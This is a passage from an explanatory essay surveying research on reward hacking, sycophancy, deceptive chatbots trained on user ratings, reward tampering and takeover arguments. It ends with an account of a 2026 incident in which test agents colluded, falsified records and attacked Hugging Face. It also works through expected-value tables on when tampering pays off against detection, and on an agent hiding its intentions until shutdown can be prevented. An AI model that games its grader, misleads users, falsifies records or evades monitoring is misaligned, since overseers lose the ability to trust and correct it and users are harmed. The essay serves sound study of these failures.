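An earlier study that Carroll worked on does not depend on those bugs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that simulated users.

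One of the four settings closely matches the empty log. A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool, which the user cannot see, returns an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from going, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

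Not all users would probably reward such answers, so the researchers made only 2% of them susceptible in the therapy-like setting. The chatbot, which was given a short description of each user's character, learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. A developer who inspected a random sample of these conversations would see mostly good advice, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

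Some attempted repairs made the problem harder to detect. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. In the therapy-like setting, adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harm, even at 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

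The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, so it can't establish how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But a model can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as a liking for agreement.

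### Why agreement scores well

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

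Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, extended this from facts to personal advice. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who imagined themselves in a dispute or discussed a real one from their own lives. Participants who got a sycophantic answer felt 25 to 62% more "in the right" than those who got a more critical one, and were 10 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about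 9% higher in quality. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect on their judgement.

Training on these ratings would reward bad advice, though Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text largely did not drop an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this kind of sycophancy. Some of those versions had been further trained only to imitate example answers, so human preferences are probably not the only cause. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

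People can also prefer an AI that misleads them about the world. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments of the AI that promoted the conspiracy as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. They also found that AI more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI increased more after talking with it.

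Participants may have preferred the misleading AI partly because, again, it agreed with them, since they had picked theories they found partly credible. The finding is also less settled than it first looked. Costello and colleagues' revised paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, adds a fourth experiment, for a total of 3,996 participants. Its abstract still states that participants preferred the misleading AI, but in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, they gave higher ratings to the AI that argued against the conspiracy.

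Checking individual claims would not fully protect a rater. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief in conspiracies shrank by about two-thirds, but it was still 4.6 points. The AI could select true facts that pointed towards a false conclusion and leave out the context. These models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure what people believe and reward, not what a model would learn from training on their ratings.

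### Does deception need an intention?

Some critics object that words like "deception" and "sycophancy" imply a motive that nobody has shown these models to have. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes human agency. Lang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception only as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Other researchers include intention in the definition.

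The objection to the wording is fair, but the problem remains, because selection on ratings is enough to produce the behaviour. Discarding the log can spread through training just as the look-up program did. Suppose the agent first discards its log by chance in 1% of installations, and each behaviour becomes more common in proportion to its average score. The odds of discarding the log then grow by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 each round, so the agent discards it in 53% of installations after ten rounds and in 99% after twenty. This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent wants or what it knows about the rater. If the rater knew the policy, both behaviours would score 0.5 and the odds would never change.

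Evolution works in a similar way. A harmless hoverfly's wasp-like stripes mislead birds, though the hoverfly has no idea what birds believe. It has the stripes because hoverflies that looked more like wasps were eaten less often.

Experiments fit this account but do not rule out intention. Williams and colleagues' training method only sampled answers at random and reinforced those that users liked. When they let a trained model reason in private before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. They caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting deliberately planted bad behaviour, but it did no better than chance on their own models. These models may have had no internal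 sign of deceit, or the detector may not have transferred to them.

Intention matters more outside training. An agent that discards logs only because this used to score well will probably keep doing so in similar tasks, and a company that discovers the trick can block it. An agent that works out what its rater will believe can find a new trick when the old one stops working. Both get the same scores during training, so the company cannot tell from the ratings which one it has.

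## Would a capable agent take over the scoring process?

An agent that misleads its rater still needs the rater to give it a high score, but it would not need the rater if it could write the score itself. The company's coding agent, for example, could overwrite the results file after every task. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to take control of its reward, even if the reward starts out as a perfect measure of what its designers want.

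### The box and the camera

Their main example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so the supervision contains no errors to exploit. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The *distal* hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera sees. Both predict the same rewards as long as the camera sees the number on the box, so the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal hypothesis and starts trying to control what the camera sees.

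People may value the state of the world and send the reward only as a message about it. But the agent can learn what they want only through more messages, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that no experiment or observation can rule out the possibility that people wanted the message itself.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists the assumptions behind this argument and explains where they can fail. One assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can only do well if it quickly works out what earns points in each new game. An agent with one narrow task may never need to work out what earns reward, because training can give it habits that work.

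The proximal hypothesis must also be plausible enough to be worth testing. Cohen thinks a chess program would have little reason to test it, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it that registers wins. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already models most of what the proximal hypothesis requires.

Designers could try to teach the agent the difference by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to cancel the reward. But a slightly longer proximal hypothesis would still fit that training: reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen suggests that enough such complications might stop an agent from considering the proximal hypothesis, and would like researchers to test this.

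Finally, the agent has to plan rationally under uncertainty and have a test it can run at little loss. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan this way, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do. A test is also useless to an agent that can't see the result, and many agents receive no rewards after training. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use, since they can't learn new goals once training ends.

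### What one test is worth

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 points per step by honest work. It can spend one step finding out whether tampering works. If it does, the agent earns 1 point on that step and on every later one. If not, it earns 0 on that step and goes back to honest work. With p for the probability that tampering works, the expected totals are

no test: 1,000 × 0.8 = 800

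one test: 1,000p + 799.2(1 − p)

A failed test loses the agent 0.8 points, and a successful one gains it 200 more points than honest work. The test is therefore worth trying if p is above 0.8 / 200.8, or about 0.4%. An agent can have reason to try tampering even when it is almost certain that the attempt will fail.

With N steps left, the threshold is 4 / (N + 4), which is 29% for ten steps and 0.0004% for a million. This is why Cohen considers *myopic* agents, which care only about the next few rewards, much safer.

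The same figures show how strong a bias against the proximal hypothesis would have to be to make the test not worth running. Suppose the agent prefers simple hypotheses and halves the odds of a hypothesis for every extra bit it takes to describe. With 1,000 steps left, the test is no longer worth running once the proximal hypothesis takes eight more bits to describe than the distal one. With a million steps left, the difference has to be 18 bits. Describing a planet with a chess computer on it would take far more than 18 extra bits, but a robot that already models its own camera might need only a few.

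So far, the agent has lost only one step when a test fails. Now suppose people may notice the test, whether or not it works, and shut the agent down after that step, so it earns nothing more.

| Chance that people notice the test | Tampering must work with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 99.9% |

If the chance of detection is much above 20%, the test isn't worthwhile even when tampering is certain to work, because the agent would be risking 800 points to gain 200. A longer future does not change this, since it increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. Higher rewards for honest work make the test harder to justify, and an agent that earns 0.99 points per step honestly would need about a 99% chance of escaping notice.

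Good monitoring and generous rewards for honest work could therefore deter an agent that would otherwise tamper. But the table uses a fixed chance of detection, which a capable agent might be able to lower.

### Hiding and waiting

In Bengio and colleagues' version of the argument, the agent doesn't need a test. People watch it so closely during training that it never gets a chance to tamper, but it still learns how computers and reinforcement learning work. It can then see that all its past successes ended with a high value in a particular memory location. Writing to that location would give it the maximum reward at every step, even when it couldn't do what people asked. Bengio and colleagues add that a trained agent keeps acting to get the rewards it expects, even if none arrive after training.

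They compare the agent to a bear cub that people train by giving it fish. The cub does tricks while it is small. Once it is a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has any reason to do tricks.

People who discovered the tampering would probably switch the agent off. A policy that maximises reward until the end of time therefore also has to prevent shutdown and secure the electricity and spare parts its computer needs. An agent that can't yet do this does better by hiding its intentions and continuing to work. In the example, the agent gives up only 0.2 points for each step it waits, but would lose 0.8 points for every remaining step if it were detected.

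A patient agent of this kind would look just like an honest one. Cohen also doubts that an agent too weak to take over would tamper, because people would shut it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad. But some models have already tampered with their rewards in experiments, so real systems do not always act this cautiously.

In an article for the technology site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent can always make it slightly more likely that the camera will see a 1 forever, by guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. They expect the agent to compete with humanity for all usable energy, and to win. This conclusion also assumes that some available course of action leads to a takeover, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people trying to stop it. The agent must also have a very long horizon and no penalty for effort, since an agent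 that cares only about the next 1,000 steps would gain little from protecting the camera against asteroids.

The interviewers objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that other advanced AI systems might keep an agent in check. Cohen replied that the agent could offer those systems maximal reward forever in return for not interfering, and that they would have no reason to refuse. This is a good objection to using reward-seeking systems as guards, but it doesn't apply to a guard that doesn't seek reward.

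### Designing the incentive away

Everitt and colleagues ask which kinds of agent have a reason to tamper. They draw the agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, with squares for its decisions, diamonds for its rewards, circles for everything else that can vary, and arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and this would increase its reward. It can therefore have such a goal only for things on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have the goal, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.

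In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds. One setting determines whether a diamond earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for rocks. At first, the settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile, and if it passes the user, the user corrects both settings. Because the agent can change its later rewards by changing the settings, the best policy for a standard agent is to set both to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

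Everitt and colleagues compared this agent with four others that maximise something different.

| What the agent maximises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Reward under whatever settings hold at the time | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward under today's settings, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward under today's settings, planning as if its later actions would follow them too | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
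| What the user really wants, inferred from evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Reward under the settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

Making a standard agent use today's settings requires only a small mathematical change. R(sₜ; θ) is the reward that settings θ give to situation sₜ. At time k, the standard agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ), which scores each future situation with the settings in place at that moment. The modified agent uses the settings at time k throughout, maximising the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ), so changing the settings later cannot directly increase its total.

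Correcting the settings can still lower the score under today's settings indirectly, because the agent will then start collecting diamonds. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid correction. An agent that plans as if it would always follow today's settings has no such reason, so it lets the user correct it, but it cannot prepare for corrections that it could have predicted.

An agent that treats the user's wishes as a latent variable, to be inferred from evidence, has no reason to falsify that evidence, because false evidence would lead it away from its goal. It may still seek more evidence, though, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate the user. The designers also have to specify how the user's behaviour depends on the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the wishes and so can't learn this from data. If the designers get it wrong, the agent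 may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

All these designs rest on assumptions about the agent's environment, including that the settings are private and affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems can read the settings, the agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate.

A correct reward function can still receive false information. In 2011, Ring and Orseau described the extreme case, a *delusion box* that gives an agent direct control over its own inputs. In the grid version, the agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. An agent that uses the same camera to find its way around has some reason not to do this, since it would lose information it needs. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can tape the pictures to that one and still see where it is going.

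Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that has covered the lens with pictures of diamonds can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, so the pictures don't increase its reward. For this to work, the reward must be based on a correct interpretation of the agent's beliefs, and the agent must sometimes be able to observe whether it has done the task.

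Everitt and colleagues prefer such designs to locks and encryption, which they expect a capable enough agent to get around. But removing the incentive to tamper does not correct a reward that was wrong from the start. They also assume that the agent maximises the quantity its designers chose, which is the most disputed point in the debate.

### Does reward become the goal?

The bear analogy makes the assumption easy to miss. A bear that takes the fish liked fish before anyone trained it. A new neural network has no liking for a number in a computer's memory, so training would have to create one.

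Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a capable agent usually won't take over its scoring process. On Turner's account, reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The computations active at those moments are mostly about trash and bins, so training builds up routines for recognising trash and throwing it away. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But it hasn't been trained to seek button presses, so knowing what the button does gives the robot no reason to press it.

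Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that care about reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward, as moving right did in CoinRun. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

Turner also thinks that agents tend to protect their early goals. A robot that cares about clearing up trash can predict that pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and that the trash would then stay where it is, so its current goal favors leaving the button alone.

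Bengio and colleagues claim that tampering is optimal. A serious objection is that training may never produce tampering, even if it gets more reward than any other policy. Tampering can't have been reinforced in an agent that has never tried it. The proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume conditions that a real agent does not meet, such as trying every action often enough.

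In a 2023 note, Turner restricts the argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of having the agent plan with a model of the world. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximises reward, would seize control of its reward. Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, as some people do, but not as their main motive.

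The original essay did not analyse language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner conceded that such a model could think about reward early in training, and that training might well reinforce those thoughts. Turner now considers the question empirical.

### Answers to Turner

Cohen responded to this argument in the Hear This Idea interview. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar game to the next has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about what it should be doing. That observation has a physical source, and the agent can interfere with that source. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Cohen calls evolution slow and crude. Human instincts have had no time to adapt to sperm banks, but a training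 algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise.

The point about unfamiliar games is weaker than it seems, because an agent can use a score as evidence about its goal without making the score its goal. A driver relies on the fuel gauge but gains nothing by moving the needle, because the driver wants fuel. The agent that infers the user's wishes in Everitt and colleagues' grid treats instructions the same way.

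Cohen argues that observations alone can't teach an agent this distinction, so the agent needs a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen describes Turner's agents as having this bias. If Turner said that a chess program just wants to win, Cohen would say the program is convinced that reward comes only from winning. On this description, they disagree about how often training produces such a bias. Turner expects it in most cases, while Cohen expects it in narrow tasks like chess but not in an agent that has to learn new goals in a world it understands well.

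Turner's essay itself gives a reason to think that broad training weakens the bias. Suppose an agent trains equally on 20 kinds of task, one of which is writing sonnets. A routine that only helps with sonnets can gain strength in just 5% of the training, while a habit of asking what the grader will accept can gain strength in every task, if what the agent learns about graders in one task carries over to the next. Turner notes that broad training would also strengthen a general interest in doing the rewarded activities.

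Researchers have since moved from asking whether reward becomes the model's goal to comparing the motives that training could produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the observation that several motives lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. A model might seek reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits like those Turner describes, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behave well in training because doing so serves that goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, admits that the original leaves out an important influence, the conclusions a model reaches when it reflects on its own motives.

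*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why reward-seeking is a natural guess about a model's goal. The goal is simple, and a model that has it needs no further reasoning to see why it should score well. The same is true of similar goals, which the essay groups together as *fitness-seeking*. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, meaning the task it is working on, while another model might want each action to be strongly reinforced. The essay describes itself as speculation.

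Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on how far ahead a reward-seeker cares about reward. A model that only wants a high score on the current task has good reason to edit the test file, but little reason to spend years preparing a takeover. Evidence that models seek reward would therefore not by itself establish the danger Cohen and Hutter describe.

### Learning what the grader accepts

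Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran the most direct experiment on this question in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained language models on programming problems with a flawed set of tests, and used a complete set to measure whether the programs worked. The flawed tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any answer, end the test run early, or commit reward tampering by changing a configuration file that controls the tests.

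The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, the model was exploiting a loophole in close to 65% of its attempts.

The agent's written reasoning changed over time. At step 20, in an example about sorting a list, the agent solved the problem honestly. At step 40 it used the object that equals everything, and its reasoning seemed to treat this as a correct solution. At step 80 its reasoning expressed uncertainty. By step 140 it wrote that it had not solved the problem and added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

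Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model about the same set of programs at different stages of training. The model first became better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference between the two. All three abilities rose before frequent cheating began, and they predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did. When the researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity linked to these abilities, the model cheated less and kept most of its programming skill. Rewarding truly correct programs reduced the cheating but left the abilities in place, and the model soon cheated again when the researchers restored the flawed reward.

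These models clearly learned to reason about their grader, and that reasoning contributed to what they did. This makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning only strengthens thoughts about the task. A model can still have the ability without the goal. Beigi and colleagues point out that it can use the same knowledge to write programs that both work and pass.

The model also switched to other loopholes when the researchers closed the ones it had been using, as a reward-seeker would. But in the experiments that changed the reward partway through, training continued under the new reward, so ordinary reinforcement could also have produced the switch. A better test would be to tell the model after training ends that a different grader will score its work, and see whether it immediately changes its approach.

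## What have trained models done?

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) was an early demonstration that gaming can lead to tampering. It trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The model was then given a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1% of trials, and in a few of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A version without the earlier training never edited the reward code. Each task was designed to be easy to exploit, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training leads to tampering.

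The strongest evidence since then comes from small experiments in which researchers keep a second, better score that they don't use in training. If this score matches the training score before training and differs from it afterwards, the training caused the difference. Companies have seen more alarming behavior in their largest models, but its causes are harder to establish.

### Games with a hidden score

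Çağatan and Zhao's grid games come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017. In one, the shortest way to the goal crosses a penalised tile. The agent loses points there only while a supervisor is present, but its hidden score drops every time. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no such gap between them. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model earned about 25 points and a hidden score of about 10 in two of its three runs, and failed to learn in the third. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points and a hidden score of about 25 in an unfinished run.

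A second game rewards a boat for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but its designers want the boat to complete laps. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, which earned them about 22 points but a hidden score near zero. An agent that completes laps can get a hidden score of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao tried to stop the model from settling on the shortcut by giving it credit for individual steps instead of whole games, letting it see more of its own history, and adding a bonus for varied output. None of these changed the result. A prompt telling the model to question the obvious move made it explore more at first, but the model still settled on the same shortcut after finding it. Training did improve real performance in a game where the reward matched the designers' goal, so the models were not simply unable to learn.

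Both failures are gaming, because the score was computed exactly as the designers had set it up. But "hacking" may be too strong a word for them. The prompts described the grid, the agent and the available moves, but not the purpose of the game. They didn't mention laps, so an agent that collected points from one arrow broke no instruction. The task was under-specified as well as badly scored. To test how much the missing instruction mattered, Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, which they had not trained, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that a version with step-by-step reasoning reached without the instruction. Missing instructions therefore explain part of the failure in that game.

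Other results were misunderstandings. In a game about crossing an island, small models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning ends the game early and loses fewer points than wandering around, so training reinforced the mistake. A misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. One model scored well in a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch for an item to collect.

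Only one of the games tests tampering. The agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, collected about 13 points, while its hidden score was 3.4. The gap suggests that it sometimes benefited from tomatoes that only looked watered. But an agent that fully exploited the bucket could collect about 55 points. Nobody had told GPT-5-mini what the bucket did, so it may have used it by accident. Çağatan and Zhao did not train a model on this game, so we don't know from their results whether reinforcement learning would make the tampering more common.

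### Answers about pictures

Models that work with images have more opportunities to game their rewards, because a simple automatic reward usually can't check what is in a picture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also depended on whether the response contained keywords from a reference answer. A larger AI model then judged which responses were hacks, such as refusals of harmless questions.

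| Model size (parameters) | Hacks when the reward checks only form | Hacks when it also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

These figures are for clear-cut questions. With ambiguous ones, the smallest model's rate under the first reward rose to 48.1%. Larger models and a better reward both helped, especially together. But even the largest model got worse under the first reward. The judge preferred its answer from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons, compared with 26.4% under the second reward.

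Adding checks to the reward sometimes increased hacking. When a third version of the reward added points for keywords about the picture's contents, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. Models could earn these points by naming objects without relating them to the image. In a separate test on charts, Yao and colleagues had another vision model judge whether the picture supported the answer, which reduced hacking.

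This is the simplest form of gaming. The researchers deliberately rewarded refusals, and a model can learn to refuse without understanding its grader. The experiment is most useful for its comparison of rewards, since nothing else changed. Its main weakness is that the judge comes from the same model family as the models it judged and may miss the same errors.

### Hacks that people can read

In these experiments, the model stores what it learned in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, kept the weights fixed and optimised the model's standing instructions. A second language model reads a batch of attempts with their rewards and proposes new instructions. If these earn more reward on the same batch, the method tests them further and adds them to a pool that it uses to develop later versions.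 Any trick the process discovers has to appear in the instructions in ordinary language.

They tested this on three tasks with loopholes. In the first, half the questions in a multiple-choice test include a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the model earns its reward by following the hint. The second rewards the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seems to trust AI. This is similar to the targeting of susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. In the third, the model has to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every possible flaw in the chain. The AI grader reads the list before it scores the chain, so a model that admits to no flaws tends to score higher. The coding agent that emptied its log had the same incentive.

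In set-ups where hacking was common, the optimised instructions described the hack more consistently than did the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. In the task with delusional ideas, the trained models' reasoning rarely explained why they agreed with some users and contradicted others. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the lines describing the hack from the instructions, hacking fell and the true reward rose. Reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as optimising the instructions.

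The researchers chose loopholes that a model can exploit without reasoning step by step, and its written reasoning is least informative in such cases. In most runs they also asked the optimiser to look for hacks, although a separate check suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on this request. The model that cleaned up the instructions was told which hack to remove, whereas a developer without that information would first have to recognise the hack in the text.

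When Beigi and colleagues questioned their coding models directly about a program, the models' answers showed more knowledge of loopholes than their reasoning had revealed while they wrote it. So if a model's reasoning never mentions the grader, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't exploiting it.

### Does hacking spread?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model knowledge of some ways to cheat on such tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that were open to those cheats. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage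 code for safety research, though training had never rewarded any of this. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

In the most surprising result, researchers told the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable, and it cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. They call giving this permission *inoculation prompting*. A plausible explanation is that cheating with permission teaches a model how to pass the tests without also teaching it to be the kind of system that breaks rules. On this account, what a model learns from a reward depends on what the behaviour meant in context as well as on the behaviour itself. The drop in wider misbehaviour is hard to explain if training simply strengthens whatever actions earned points.

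Telling a model that it may cheat does not fix the error in its scoring. A coding agent trained with such a prompt would still write look-up programs, and its customers would still get programs that don't work. The researchers also told the model about the cheats and chose environments where the cheats worked, so their study is good evidence about what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but weaker evidence about how often models learn to cheat unaided.

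Beigi and colleagues found some supporting evidence in open models. Versions of a model with more knowledge of the gap between passing tests and being correct also misbehaved more in tests outside programming. But two things that both grow during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other, so this comparison can't establish that knowledge of the grader caused the wider misbehaviour.

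### Large models on their own tests

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The paper describes cheating on programming and research tasks by models that had not been deliberately trained to cheat. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster and rewrote the clock that timed it, so the program only appeared fast. This is reward tampering, because the model corrupted the information its score was based on. Other cases, such as retrieving the answer the scoring program had already computed, are gaming.

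Cheating was far more common in tasks where the model could see how METR would score it. This fits the argument that an exploit's rarity in ordinary output is weak evidence about how often an agent that can read its grader will use it. When asked, o3 consistently acknowledged that the user did not want this kind of cheating, so ignorance is not a good explanation. However, a model may answer a question about cheating correctly without using that knowledge while it works, and METR could not trace how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour.

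### The July 2026 incident

A year later, the same kind of behaviour affected other people's computers. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a secret code called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

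Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research wrote the most detailed account of what followed, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most of these records appear to have small gaps, and some appear to break off early. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack joined in quickly. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6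 Sol, which was already on the market.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They then spent days on further research because they had wrongly concluded, from a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them if they had got the flag by cheating. This belief led them to pursue three kinds of tampering: replacing the software they had to break into with an easier version, falsifying the records, and interfering with the grading itself. According to Wijk and colleagues, this work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find the results of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked.

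In its own technical report, published in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues consider learning about the scorer the more important motive. The difference matters because looking up an answer is gaming, while studying a scorer in order to fool it can be preparation for tampering. Wijk and colleagues reasonably point out that many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. They also base their view on the agents' recorded reasoning and on messages traced to the agents that wrote them.

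The agents built easier versions of many target programs, but the investigators never saw one replace the original. About 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some of the recorded steps. All the falsifications they found were small tests, and they found no evidence that agents had erased earlier steps by July 13, the end of the period they examined. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the records it gave the investigators, although the agents' preparations for the falsification remained visible there. On either account, the incident is strong evidence that models will try to tamper, but much weaker evidence that they can already raise their scores by doing so.

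Whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they said it was to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI also found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents may not have expected a person to read the records.

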